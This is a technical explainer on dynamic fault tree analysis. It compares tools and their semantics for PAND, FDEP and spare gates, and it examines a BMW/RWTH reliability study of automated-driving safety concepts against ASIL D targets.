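DFTCalc, a tool by Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues, instead builds the chain piece by piece. It starts with a small chain for each gate and basic event, joins two of them, hides the signals that no other element uses, merges states that behave alike, and then joins the next. Katoen and Stoelinga report that, for a fault-tolerant parallel computer, the largest intermediate chain in DFTCalc's predecessor, CORAL, had 1,325 states, against 32,757 for the older tool Galileo. CORAL took 65 seconds and Galileo took 13,111. A weakness of the piecewise method is that each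 small chain must cover situations that never arise in the complete tree. A modernised version of Galileo's approach, which treats the tree as a whole, solved 11% more of a set of 164 problems than the piecewise method did.

### Stopping early, with guaranteed bounds

If failures are rare, most of the states in a chain are also extremely unlikely. Consider 100 parts that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour over 10,000 hours. The probability that four or more of them fail is less than four in a million. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of failed parts, but only 166,751 of them contain three parts or fewer. (If order mattered throughout, there would still be fewer than a million sequences of up to three failures.)

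The program builds only the likely part of the chain and computes the failure probability twice. For the upper bound, it counts every state at the edge of the explored region as a system failure. For the lower bound, it assumes the system never fails once it reaches the edge. The true value lies between the two. If the gap is too wide, the program explores further, beginning with states that are both likely and uncertain. In a small example on Katoen's slides, one such step narrows the range from 0.023–0.974 to 0.145–0.535. For the largest of the BMW models, 206,410 of about 5.18 million states were enough to bring the error within 1%.

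MTTF needs different assumptions at the edge, because a system that never fails has no finite MTTF. The pessimistic version assumes that the next failure of any part makes the system fail, and the optimistic version assumes that the system survives until every remaining part has failed. The optimistic version works only if the system always fails once all its parts have, in whatever order, which is not true of a lone PAND gate. Katoen and Stoelinga also found that tightening the optimistic bound took 90 to 99% of the computing time.

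These bounds are stronger than an ordinary estimate, but they hold only for the model, so they don't cover a common cause that the engineer left out of it.

### Decision diagrams, simulation and proof

For a static tree, no chain is necessary. A *binary decision diagram* asks about one basic event at a time, branches on the answer, and merges branches that lead to the same remaining question. For the voting gate over computers A, B and C, the first question is whether A has failed. If it has, one more failure is enough, and if not, both of the others must fail:

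$$P = p_A\,\bigl[1-(1-p_B)(1-p_C)\bigr] + (1-p_A)\,p_B\,p_C$$

Each computer appears only once on any path through the diagram, so the result is correct even though each is under two AND gates in the written-out tree. The diagrams can grow exponentially in the worst case but are usually fast. They cannot represent order or activation, so *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) converts the dynamic subtrees into Markov chains and uses a decision diagram for the static remainder. This works well for trees whose upper levels are mostly AND and OR gates, but it doesn't help with a tree whose parts are all joined by a PAND gate at the top.

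Simulation also avoids building the chain. The program draws a random failure time for every part, applies the gates to find when the system fails, and repeats. It needs little memory and works with almost any lifetime distribution. But safety-critical systems rarely fail, so a plain simulation needs many runs. It needs about a million to estimate a probability of one in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that value, and about a hundred billion for a probability of one in a billion.

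*Importance sampling* reduces this number by making failures artificially frequent and then weighting each simulated failure by the ratio of its true probability to its artificial one. Choosing which failures to make more frequent is difficult, and a poor choice can make the estimate worse. The simulator DFTRES, by Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga, makes this choice with little input from the user and handles systems with failure probabilities below 10⁻³⁰. The result is still a statistical estimate with a confidence level, without the guarantee that the two bounds of a partial chain provide. Katoen and Stoelinga wonder whether that is a real disadvantage when the failure rates in the model are often estimates themselves.

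Elderhalli and colleagues instead prove a formula for the whole tree in the HOL4 proof checker. The formula holds for any lifetime distribution with a density, so an engineer can insert particular distributions later without repeating the proof. But the proof takes considerable manual work. Their example, a device that assists the heart, has only ten basic events, which reduce to six ways for the system to fail. Because these can overlap, the formula adds and subtracts 63 terms, one for each non-empty selection from the six, and a seventh way to fail would raise the number to 127. In their earlier work, the proof checker only confirmed that a simplified tree was equivalent to the original. Storm then computed the probabilities from the simplified tree, with up to six times fewer states.

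### The tools available now

Storm is free software and still accepts dynamic fault trees as input. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe it as a decade old, and its latest release, version 1.13.0, came out in May 2026. Katoen, one of Storm's developers, reports that on a public collection of 369 benchmark problems, Storm solved more in one second than DFTCalc or DFTRES did in an hour. The comparison allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴. That tolerance is tight for a benchmark but too loose to check the ASIL D target, which corresponds to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 hours.

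Most safety engineers would rather draw a fault tree than type one, so RWTH Aachen University, the University of Twente and the company DGB Technologies built SAFEST, a graphical editor and simulator that uses Storm for its calculations, according to Storm's *SAFEST tool* (2023). SAFEST is not yet a routine industrial product. The research project PrimaVera warns that it can't import or export the file formats other tools commonly use, and that its developers have tried it in only a limited number of case studies. Academic users can get a free licence, according to course notes by the university group FTSRG.

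Import and export matter because carmakers seldom draw a fault tree from scratch. Ansys' *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* describes how an engineer using medini analyze, a commercial safety tool, can derive much of the tree from an existing system design and take the failure rates from the component data. The tree then changes when the design does. A team loses this link if it has to rebuild its trees by hand in a second program to get dynamic gates.

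### Lifetimes without a constant rate

Because the rates in a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) are constant, a working part is as likely to fail in the next hour when it is old as when it is new. For a part that wears out, this can be badly wrong even if the average lifetime is right.

*Phase-type distributions* restore some memory by dividing a part's life into stages. Suppose a part passes through two hidden stages before it fails, leaving each at twice the original rate. Its mean life is still 100,000 hours, but its probability of failing within the first 10,000 drops from 0.095 to 0.018 because it must complete both stages. With four stages and the same mean, the probability drops to 0.0008. For an AND gate over two such parts, using two stages for each reduces the failure probability from 0.00906 to 0.00031, a bigger change than any choice of gate made in the table above. Other arrangements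 of stages produce many early failures and a few parts that last.

Enough stages can closely approximate any lifetime distribution, but every stage adds states. A part with ten stages has eleven states, while an ordinary basic event has two, so five such parts have 161,051 combinations instead of 32. Fixed times, such as an inspection exactly every 1,000 hours, need especially many stages because the length of each stage is random. Katoen and Stoelinga recommend simulation for such cases.

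The stages describe a part's own progress towards its one failure. They could model a camera's ageing realistically, but adding more stages to the camera's basic event would not model an error rate that rises whenever the car faces the sun, because that rate depends on the road and the time of day.

### Rates that nobody knows exactly

Redundancy amplifies errors in the failure rates. If both rates in the cold spare example are really 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the failure probability is 0.0175 instead of 0.00468, almost four times as high. With a second spare, the factor would approach eight.

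The simplest precaution is to run the calculation with the lowest and the highest plausible rates. Fuzzy fault trees refine this by replacing each probability with a function that gives every possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1 (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, 2025). "About 0.01", for example, might have degree 1 at 0.01 and fall linearly to 0 at 0.008 and 0.012. For any chosen degree α, the values with at least that degree form an interval, called an *α-cut*. In this example, the cut at α = 0.5 runs from 0.009 to 0.011. The analyst calculates the tree once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends, then repeats this for other values of α, so N cuts take 2N runs of an ordinary algorithm. In the paper's tests, ten cuts took less than three seconds for each of 125 trees, which averaged 239 nodes. Because the degrees are not probabilities,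 a manufacturer can't use the result to determine how likely the true risk is to exceed a limit.

Dang and colleagues' method applies to static trees, and they leave dynamic ones to future work. Using only the ends of each interval depends on *coherence*, meaning that the failure of a part never makes the system less likely to fail. A PAND gate breaks this rule. If A's failure rate stays at 10⁻⁵ per hour and B's lies somewhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the probability that PAND (A, B) has failed after 10,000 hours is 0.0045 at the low end of B's range and 0.0099 at the high end, but 0.029 near 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The worst case lies inside the range because a very reliable B seldom fails and a very unreliable B nearly always fails before A.

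An analyst with a dynamic tree therefore has to test values inside the range as well. Ghadhab and colleagues make this easier by keeping the rates as symbols, so that a new set of values doesn't require a new tree. Storm can also work with intervals directly. Storm (2026) introduced this feature for discrete-time chains in March and extended it in May, but a dynamic fault tree produces a continuous-time chain.

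## Why can two tools give different answers for the same tree?

One of Katoen's slides shows a tree with two gates and two basic events on which two programs disagree by a factor of more than 20. DFTCalc puts the probability that it fails within one time unit at 0.0175, and Storm puts it at 0.3935. In the text format of the older tool Galileo, which both programs read, the tree looks like this:

```
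toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "X" "B";
"X" or "A" "B";
"A" lambda=0.1 dorm=0;
"B" lambda=0.5 dorm=0;
```

The OR gate X has inputs A and B, and the PAND gate Z has X as its left-hand input and B as its right-hand input. If A fails first, X fails with it, and Z fails when B follows. The result is ambiguous if B fails while A still works, because B's failure makes X fail at the same moment. One reading is that X failed no later than B, so the order is correct and Z fails. The other is that B failed while X was still working, so Z becomes fail-safe.

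On the first reading, Z fails whenever B does, with probability $1-e^{-0.5} = 0.3935$. On the second, Z fails only if A fails before B, and the PAND formula derived earlier gives a probability of 0.0175. Each program calculated the correct probability for the reading it used.

Suppose A is the processor of a safety monitor and B is a power supply that feeds both the monitor and the main driving channel. Z is the loss of the main channel when no monitor is left to stop the car. If the supply fails, both lose power at the same time and nothing stops the car, so 0.3935 is the right answer. If the monitor has a battery that lasts long enough for an emergency stop, 0.0175 is closer. An engineer could easily draw the same tree for both cars.

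The gap is wider at realistic hardware rates. With 1,000 FIT for each event and 10,000 hours of driving, the two readings give averages of about 995 and 5 FIT, so only the second is below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT.

### Failures at the same instant

Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016) point out in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* that two basic events that fail independently at their own rates have zero probability of failing at exactly the same instant. Simultaneous failures therefore come from something shared, such as event B above or the trigger of a functional dependency (FDEP). Elderhalli and colleagues add two terms to their definition of the warm spare gate because a main part and its spare may depend on the same trigger.

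Junges and colleagues distinguish an *inclusive* PAND gate, which treats simultaneous failures as being in order, from an *exclusive* one, which does not. An exclusive gate would give 0.0175 for Katoen's example. However, according to Storm's *DFT Input formats*, the program analyses only the inclusive variants of the PAND and priority-OR gates, although it reads both.

Separate hardware parts rarely fail at exactly the same time, but two cameras facing the same low sun are much more likely to. If an engineer models the glare as a common trigger, the tool's convention for simultaneous failures determines the output of every PAND gate above the cameras.

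### The route a failure takes

Even with an inclusive gate, tools can disagree on Katoen's example because they process the consequences of B's failure one at a time and may do so in different orders. Storm and Galileo evaluate a gate only after all its children. They therefore update X before Z, and Z fails because both its inputs have already failed. The semantics behind DFTCalc (the rules that define what a tree means) allows any order, so B's failure may propagate to Z before X is updated.

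FDEPs raise the same problem. The shared power supply can also be drawn as PAND (A, B) with a dependency that makes A fail when B does. Galileo's semantics applies dependencies before it evaluates any gate, so A and B count as failing together, and an inclusive PAND gate fails. Storm's semantics evaluates the gates first, so the PAND gate is already fail-safe by the time A fails.

Under Storm's published rules, the shared supply gives 0.3935 if the engineer draws it with an OR gate and 0.0175 with an FDEP. Whether OR gates can replace FDEPs is disputed, but under these rules they can't if a PAND gate depends on the result. Volk and colleagues made dependent events fail just after their trigger to avoid problems with cause and effect, and because it settles some conflicts over spare parts.

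Some trees have no consistent reading, and Junges and colleagues reject them as ill-formed. In their example, the failure of an exclusive priority-OR gate over A and B triggers B through an FDEP. When A fails alone, the gate fails, which makes B fail at the same instant. But the gate should not fail if A and B fail together, and without its failure nothing triggers B. A car model whose functional blocks feed each other in a loop needs checking for this paradox, although only loops through an order-dependent gate can produce it.

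### Two gates, one spare

Suppose one power supply feeds two main computers, A and B, and nothing else makes them fail. Spare gate S1 uses A, spare gate S2 uses B, and both can switch to the same cold spare C, which has its own power. When the supply fails, both gates need C at the same instant but only one can use it, a situation called a *spare race*.

If an AND gate joins S1 and S2, it does not matter which of them gets the spare, C, because the system fails when C does. It does matter under PAND (S1, S2), which requires S1 to fail before S2. If S2 gets the spare, S1 fails immediately and S2 fails later, when C does, so the PAND gate fails. If S1 gets the spare, S2 fails first and the PAND gate is fail-safe. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for both the supply and C, the probability of failure within 10,000 hours is 0.00468 if S2 gets the spare and zero if S1 does.

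Galileo's semantics chooses at random, with equal odds, which gate claims C, and this gives 0.00234. Storm's semantics does not specify which dependency acts first. That order determines which computer fails first, and that computer's gate claims C. In a real car, a few lines of software would make this choice, and an engineer who knows them can work out which of the two answers applies.

Repair also creates races. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes a case where two spare gates share one spare and every part is broken. If a mechanic repairs the spare first, later failures depend on which gate takes it.

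Spare gates nested inside other spare gates can claim early or late, and in the radio example this choice decided which radio got the battery. Storm's semantics uses early claiming, while DFTCalc's uses late claiming. Late claiming also leaves open when some failures occur. Suppose the reserve radio is switched off, its power adaptor has failed and the main radio has taken the battery. The reserve radio's power unit could either count as failed already, which Junges and colleagues call *early failing*, or fail only when someone switches the radio on, which they call *late failing*. The power unit fails before the battery under early failing and after it under late failing, so a PAND gate over the two would give different results. They consider nested spares with late claiming poorly supported in the existing semantics.

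### Five semantics from one Petri net

Junges and colleagues show that one Petri net can represent all five interpretations. Its places and transitions stay the same, and only two settings change.

One setting is the *priority* of each immediate transition. When several could fire, the one with the highest priority goes first. Giving every gate a lower priority than its children makes failures travel bottom-up. FDEPs act before the gates if they have the highest priority, and last if they have the lowest. Equal priorities everywhere allow any order. In Katoen's tree, B's failure enables two transitions, one that makes X fail and one that makes Z fail-safe, and whichever fires first blocks the other outcome for Z.

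The second setting determines what happens when several transitions with equal priority could fire at the same moment. The choice among them can be random, with weights setting the probabilities, or it can be left open. Computer scientists call an open choice *non-determinism*, meaning that the model lists the options without giving them probabilities.

Three features are enough to distinguish all five semantics: how failures propagate, when FDEPs take effect, and how open choices are treated. The table also lists the rule for nested spares, and its last column shows the result of applying each set of rules to Katoen's tree with an inclusive gate.

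| Semantics | Route of failures | FDEPs act | Nested spares | Competing steps | Katoen's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Bottom-up | Before gates | Not supported | Random, equal odds | 0.3935 |
| DFTCalc | Any order | Among gates | Late claiming | Open everywhere | 0.0175 to 0.3935 |
| Storm | Bottom-up | After gates | Early claiming | Open for FDEPs | 0.3935 |
| Older Petri-net semantics | Any order | Among gates | Not supported | Random, equal odds | 0.2055 |
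| Junges and colleagues' own | Bottom-up | Before gates | Early claiming | Open for PAND and spare gates | 0.3935 |

The older Petri-net semantics gives a third answer, halfway between the other two, because it selects one of two outcomes at random, with equal probability, whenever B fails first.

The table compares definitions, but a program may not follow its definition exactly. Junges and colleagues note that an algorithm meant to implement Galileo's semantics gives deviating results for trees where a gate triggers an FDEP.

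### From one probability to a range

A continuous-time Markov chain needs a probability for every jump, so it can't represent an open choice. *A Rigorous, Compositional, and Extensible Framework for Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, which set out the semantics that DFTCalc uses, gives this as the reason a fault tree can't always be modeled as a chain. Storm and DFTCalc use models that combine random delays with open choices. For such a model, the solver finds the choices that give the lowest and highest failure probabilities.

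Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues, in *DFTCalc*, describe a web form where the user selects "min" or "max" for these cases, and the form is set to "min" in their screenshot. Katoen doesn't say which setting produced 0.0175, but it is exactly the lower end of the range for his tree, and Storm's answer is the upper end. The two programs may therefore disagree less than the slide suggests, and an engineer who had used DFTCalc to calculate both ends would have seen the problem.

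Whether to use the minimum or the maximum depends on who makes the choice in the real system. If nobody controls it, the maximum is the cautious figure. Renganathan's *Semantics of Non-Deterministic Repairable Fault Trees* describes earlier work that treats the open choice as a recovery action, which designers can select to make the system more reliable. The minimum is then a target that software could reach by making the right choices.

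A result includes a range only when the semantics leaves a choice open. Storm returns a single number for Katoen's tree because its bottom-up rule resolves that choice. A single number therefore doesn't show that the tree has only one interpretation.

### When the order can be fixed safely

The open choices often don't affect the result. When the disconnected cable at the railway crossing disables four sensors, the sensors can fail in 24 orders in the model, but a voting gate ends up in the same state after any of them. Volk and colleagues made Storm detect such cases from the tree's structure and explore only one order. They report that the vast majority of trees in the literature have no open choices left after these reductions, and Arnold and colleagues also say that usually none remain.

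An engineer can apply the same reasoning by hand. If simultaneous failures pass only through AND, OR and voting gates, any order gives the same result. If they reach a PAND gate, or cause two spare gates to claim the same part, the engineer needs to justify the order from the design. For repairable trees, *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* gives conditions under which the probability is the same however these choices are made. No main part may belong to more than one spare gate, and no part under a spare gate may be connected to an FDEP. The conditions also require fixed rules for repairing parts and assigning spares.

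*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) avoids races between failing parts in a similar way, by ruling out simultaneous failures of basic elements. This simplifies the calculation but excludes the common causes that matter most when two channels share a power supply or a view of the road.

### Dialects in 2026, and what to write down

The differences persist. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) note that dynamic fault trees exist in "different dialects". They built a toolchain that combines fault trees with trees of possible cyberattacks, translates the result into Galileo's format and passes it to Storm. They tested it on a drone whose software can reconfigure itself in operation. They leave FDEP and spare gates out of their attack trees because the meaning of these gates remains controversial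 when safety and security are combined.

Pekaric and colleagues accept the remaining differences because they use only the change in the result over time, not its absolute value. This only partly helps, because they still allow PAND gates, and in Katoen's tree even the trend depends on the dialect. Doubling A's failure rate raises the result from 0.0175 to 0.0339 in one dialect but leaves it at 0.3935 in another.

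*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) warns that results for static trees can also vary with the tool and its algorithm, and that some methods may list unrealistic failure scenarios alongside the minimal cut sets. It recommends that analysts understand how their tool works.

For a dynamic tree, an analyst should keep the result together with the input file, the program's name and version, the exact command and the error bound. Storm's output includes some of these details. For its example of a motorcycle with a spare wheel, the output lists the version, the command line and the model type, a continuous-time Markov chain with 10 states. If the model type shows that choices remain open, the report should give both the minimum and the maximum.

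The record should also include the conventions that the program doesn't print: whether PAND gates are inclusive or exclusive, the timing of FDEPs, and whether claiming is early or late. Ghadhab and colleagues summarize the gates only intuitively in their automotive study and refer readers to a separate paper for the corner cases, so anyone repeating their calculation in another program also needs that paper. Storm's *GSPN semantics for DFTs* explains how to export a tree as a Petri net and open it in a graphical editor, where a reviewer can check how the gates connect.

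A quicker check is to run Katoen's five-line tree and then the version with an FDEP before trusting a new program with a larger model. Each run takes a fraction of a second, and together the results show how the program handles a common cause under a PAND gate.

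## What did dynamic fault trees show about safety concepts for automated driving?

Engineers at BMW and researchers at RWTH Aachen University used these gates to compare ways of keeping an automated car under control when its hardware fails. *Model-Based Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2017) first reported the work. The 2019 journal version by Ghadhab and colleagues added measures and reworked some of the models. The top event of every tree is wrong vehicle guidance, meaning the car follows an unsafe trajectory. This hazard is rated ASIL D, which limits it to 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour).

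### Three concepts, and the computers they run on

Each concept contains two or three *paths*. A path consists of a perception block that feeds a planning block, which outputs a trajectory for the car to follow.

In triple modular redundancy, three paths each do the whole job at ASIL B, and an ASIL D voter discards any path that disagrees with the other two. In the model, the car loses safe guidance once two paths have failed.

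Another concept pairs a nominal path with a safety path. The nominal path drives comfortably but has no safety rating (QM, or quality management, in ISO 26262). The safety path has simpler perception and planning but meets ASIL D, and it runs continuously in hot standby. A checking block tests whether the nominal trajectory lies within the safe range computed by the safety path. If it doesn't, the safety path takes over and the car counts as *degraded*, meaning it still drives safely but with fewer functions.

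In the remaining concept, an ASIL D main path detects its own hardware failures and reports them to a switch, which then activates a fallback path from cold standby. If the main path missed a pedestrian while its hardware was working correctly, it would send no such report. The 2017 version rated the fallback at ASIL B and the 2019 version at ASIL D.

How well a safety concept works depends on where its blocks run. Architecture A has one driver-assistance computer, B has three, and C has two. Each also has an integration computer, which can host the voter or the checker, and smaller control units for the steering, brakes and powertrain. On B, the safety path runs on two processor cores in lock-step, both executing the same program. On C, it runs on one computer in encoded form, which adds information to the data to expose hardware errors but puts a heavier load on the processor.

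### Building the tree in layers

Ghadhab and colleagues build each tree from three layers. The system layer at the top lists the tasks that the car must perform, such as planning a trajectory, selecting one and managing the actuators. An OR gate joins the tasks, because losing any one of them is enough to lose safe guidance. A task with several paths fails only when all of them have failed, so an AND gate joins paths that run in parallel and a spare gate joins a path to its cold standby. For the concept with a main and a fallback path, a simplified version looks like this:

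```
Wrong vehicle guidance                 [OR]
├── No path can plan a trajectory      [SPARE: main path, then fallback]
├── Switch block fails                 [OR]
│   ├── Stuck on the wrong path        [PAND: switching, then main input]
│   └── All inputs are wrong           [AND]
└── Actuator management fails
```

The block layer models why a block fails. The standard block has an OR gate over three causes: its computer has failed, it has an internal fault, or one of its inputs is wrong. Some blocks need a different tree. The voter, for example, tolerates one wrong input, so a voting gate replaces the OR gate over its inputs.

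Component manufacturers typically supply the trees for the hardware layer, which trace the failure of each computer or bus to its parts. Two kinds of dependency connect the layers: functional dependencies run from each computer and bus to the blocks that rely on it, and activation dependencies run from those blocks to the hardware.

Moving a block to another computer therefore changes only a few dependencies in the tree. A Python program makes these connections and produces the complete tree in milliseconds. Engineers still draw the upper two layers by hand. Ghadhab and colleagues defend this because a block diagram shows a voter and a planner as similar boxes with incoming arrows, and only someone who knows the design can tell that the voter tolerates a bad input.

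### What the dynamic gates contribute

The PAND gate models a switch that fails before it is needed, which the static tree could not capture for the car with computers A and B. The spare gate models the cold fallback path. No two spare gates compete for the same standby, so the rules on early and late claiming don't apply. According to Ghadhab and colleagues, the order in which functional dependencies act doesn't affect the results, so they fix one order and obtain an ordinary Markov chain.

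Functional dependencies do most of the connecting work, both along the data flow between blocks and around the feedback loops described earlier.

The hardware trees use sequence enforcers where a safety mechanism catches most faults. The guideline volume of ISO 26262 includes such a constraint, drawn as a boxed letter L. A fault causes a hardware failure if the mechanism doesn't cover that kind of fault or has already broken. A PAND gate over the mechanism and the fault would stop working after the first caught fault, as explained earlier. At the study's rates, a covered transient fault occurs about 10 times as often as its mechanism breaks. The probability of an uncaught fault over 10,000 hours is then 0.035 with the sequence enforcer, 0.026 with a PAND gate, and 0.060 with a static AND gate.

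Part of that gap would probably disappear in their software, which discards any transient fault that doesn't immediately bring the system down. A caught fault would therefore never block the PAND gate. With the sequence enforcer, the tree is correct without relying on the software to discard these faults.

### Rates and scenarios

Ghadhab and colleagues chose the failure rates for illustration and state that neither the rates nor the designs describe any BMW system. They set the failure rate of sensors, actuators and control units at 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a driver-assistance computer, transient faults occur at 10⁻⁴ per hour and permanent ones at 10⁻⁵. The safety mechanism itself fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and covers 99% of faults at ASIL D, 90% at ASIL B and 60% at QM. The computer for encoded execution has fault rates ten times as high because of its extra load, and its coverage is 99.9%.

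In most scenarios, at least two of the four sensors and all four actuators must work. The failure rates below are averages over 10,000 hours of operation.

| Scenario | Design | Basic events | States | Failures per hour | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Three voting paths, three computers | 76 | 5,377 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 86,000 h |
| II | Nominal and safety path, three computers | 70 | 5,953 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 340,000 h |
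| III | Nominal and encoded safety path, two computers | 57 | 1,153 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 110,000 h |
| IV | Main and fallback path, two computers | 57 | 385 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 310,000 h |
| V | Nominal and safety path, one computer | 58 | 193 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 69,000 h |
| VI | As II, without the integration computer | 65 | 1,201 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 340,000 h |
| VII | As II, with five computers, two buses, eight sensors, seven actuators | 96 | 109,369 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 280,000 h |
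| VIII | As VII, with eight computers | 114 | 5,179,105 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 270,000 h |

The clearest result comes from comparing II with V. Both use a nominal path and a safety path, but V puts them on one computer and fails six times as often. V never reaches a degraded state, because a computer failure disables both paths at once.

By a hand calculation from the stated rates, most of V's failure probability of 0.060 comes from the shared computer. With ASIL D coverage, the computer has a probability of about 0.05 of failing within 10,000 hours, and about 0.035 of that comes from transient faults that arrive after the safety mechanism has failed undetected. The trees include no test of the mechanism during those hours, whereas a real car could check it every time it starts.

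Ghadhab and colleagues rank II and IV above III, and III above I. They explain that guidance fails in II only after it loses the nominal path and both lock-stepped copies of the safety path, while I and III fail after losing two paths. This is a generous view of lock-step, because engineers normally use it to detect a fault by comparing two results, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which core is right.

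### Why the best designs come out alike

Even in the best scenarios, the failure rate is a hundred times the ASIL D limit. No arrangement of paths could have brought it under the limit, because the car needs all four actuators and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the limit. Together the actuators contribute 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 40% of the total for scenarios II and IV. If each actuator also has its own control unit, as the architecture drawings suggest, parts without a backup account for about 80% of the total.

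Scenarios VII and VIII fail more often than II, even though they have more computers and a second bus, mainly because they have seven actuators that must all work instead of four. The three extra actuators and their control units would add about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the failure rate, which is most of the observed increase.

The safety concepts therefore affect only a small part of the result. In the 2017 version, which has more precise figures, Ghadhab and colleagues give scenario II a failure probability of 0.0102 over 10,000 hours. Failures that strike a fully working car account for 0.00998 of this. The remaining 0.0002 or so, from cases where the car first degrades and then fails, is only 2% of the total, but it averages about 20 FIT, twice the ASIL D limit. If the actuators were reliable enough to meet the target, the order of failures could determine whether the whole design met it.

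### How long a degraded car can keep driving

A car that has lost its nominal path can go on, and the manufacturer has to decide for how long. Most of the measures for this question can't be computed from a static tree, since they depend on the state that the system passes through on its way to failure. The study's main figures for the three concepts with degraded states are:

| Measure | II | III | IV |
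|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of having degraded or failed by 10,000 h | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| Probability of failing by then without degrading first | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Probability of degrading by then and failing within the next hour | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mean time from degradation to failure | 230,000 h | 21,000 h | 160,000 h |

The formula in the last row weights the remaining time by the probability that the car ever degrades but does not divide by that probability afterwards, so it understates the average for cars that do degrade.

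Scenarios II and IV have almost the same overall failure rate, but customers would notice that more cars lose their full functions in II. About 4% of cars in II do so within 10,000 hours while remaining safe, compared with about 0.6% in IV. The safety mechanism misses 40% of faults in the nominal path of II, which runs at QM, and 1% in the main path of IV, which runs at ASIL D.

Dividing the third row by the share of cars that degrade gives the risk of failing in the hour after degradation. This risk is about one in a million in II and IV, close to the average hourly risk over the car's whole life, and six or seven in a million in III. On these figures, a driver in II or IV gains little by stopping immediately instead of finishing the trip. Ghadhab and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the sum of two risks, that of failing without degradation and that of failing within an hour of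 it. The second risk is so small that the length of the drive after degradation hardly changes the sum.

Another measure identifies the most dangerous degraded state instead of averaging over all degraded states. Analysts can also mark parts as already failed, and the program computes every measure from the states those failures could have produced. This would let a manufacturer estimate the risk over the next hour for a car that has just reported a broken radar and a failed data bus.

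### Sensitivity and computing time

To test how much the ranking depends on their assumptions, Ghadhab and colleagues raised and lowered the fault coverage in scenarios III and IV by one ASIL level. Better coverage made only a marginal difference in IV but a larger one in III, so improving fault detection helps some architectures more than others. They conclude that their rankings hold only for the assumed failure rates. They kept those rates fixed in this test, although the actuators' failure rate limits the results more than coverage does in the best designs.

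The analysis takes less time than five million states might suggest. On an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, converting scenario VIII into a Markov chain took 34 minutes, while every other scenario took about 12 seconds or less. Computing the most demanding measure of degraded operation then took another 50 minutes. With the partial chain described earlier, computing the failure probability of VIII to within 1% took only 12 seconds.

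Ghadhab and colleagues have published anonymised trees for all eight scenarios and the Storm commands to analyse them, so readers can repeat the calculations. However, the sample command sets the time limit to 100,000, while the accompanying text gives 10,000.

### The perception block never makes a mistake

The study assumes in every scenario that the function blocks have no internal faults, although the tree for a standard block can include them. The perception block can therefore give a wrong picture of the road only if its computer, a bus, or too many sensors fail. Two perception blocks on separate computers fail together only through something that the tree connects to both, such as a bus or the sensors, so the tree leaves out scenes that confuse both blocks.

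The rule that discards transient hardware faults unless they directly cause the top event also depends on the assumptions that a restart clears such faults completely, that they disappear quickly, and that nothing else fails while a fault lasts.

Scenario II shows the effect of this rule. The nominal path's safety mechanism misses 40% of transient faults, so uncaught ones occur at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 0.4 per car over 10,000 hours. If each of them counted as degradation, roughly a third of cars would degrade from this cause alone. The study's figure is about 4%, which matches what permanent faults produce by themselves. The rule may be reasonable for a computer that restarts in a moment, and Ghadhab and colleagues list a more rigorous treatment of transient faults as future work.

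A less visible assumption in the hardware tree is that a permanent fault causes a hardware failure only if the mechanism misses it. But detecting a burnt-out processor doesn't repair it. A real computer would often have to shut down after detecting such a fault, and the car would lose that path, so the figures for degraded operation are probably too favourable.

The study also assumes that a failed block doesn't disturb other blocks on the same computer. An engineer could relax this assumption by adding more functional dependencies, and could use the empty place for internal faults to add a basic event for perception errors. Adding this event wouldn't change the tree's structure, but the event would need a failure rate and would be subject to the rule that a failure is either permanent or has no lasting effect.

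### Would a static tree have been enough?

Ghadhab and colleagues did not analyse their scenarios with a static fault tree for comparison. Evidence for that comparison comes from Schmid's doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262* (2021), which models a car with a nominal channel and a fallback channel in hot standby. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), by Schmid and colleagues, reports that BMW was already road-testing a two-channel system of this kind.

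Schmid kept the fault tree static but divided time into phases: 6,000 hours of vehicle life, a 4-hour drive, 4 hours of automated driving within it, and 0.01 hours (36 seconds) on the fallback channel. Each component has a separate basic event for each relevant phase. An AND gate can then combine a failure of the primary steering during automated driving with a failure of the secondary brake during those 36 seconds. The phases already fix the order of the failures, so the gate doesn't have to check it. The tree also includes the diagnostic tests that run before each drive and before each activation of the automated mode, which the BMW and RWTH trees lack.

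To check the result, Schmid modeled the same system with a Markov model that tracks the order exactly. With component failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the two models' probabilities of violating the safety goal differed by 0.1%. The difference stayed within about 0.1% when he changed the length of the phases, and near or below 1% when he changed the diagnostic coverage. It grew to about 8% and 13% only when he raised the failure rates of the two channels to 10⁻⁴ per hour. Since the limits in ISO 26262 are powers of ten, he considers the static tree accurate enough to demonstrate compliance.

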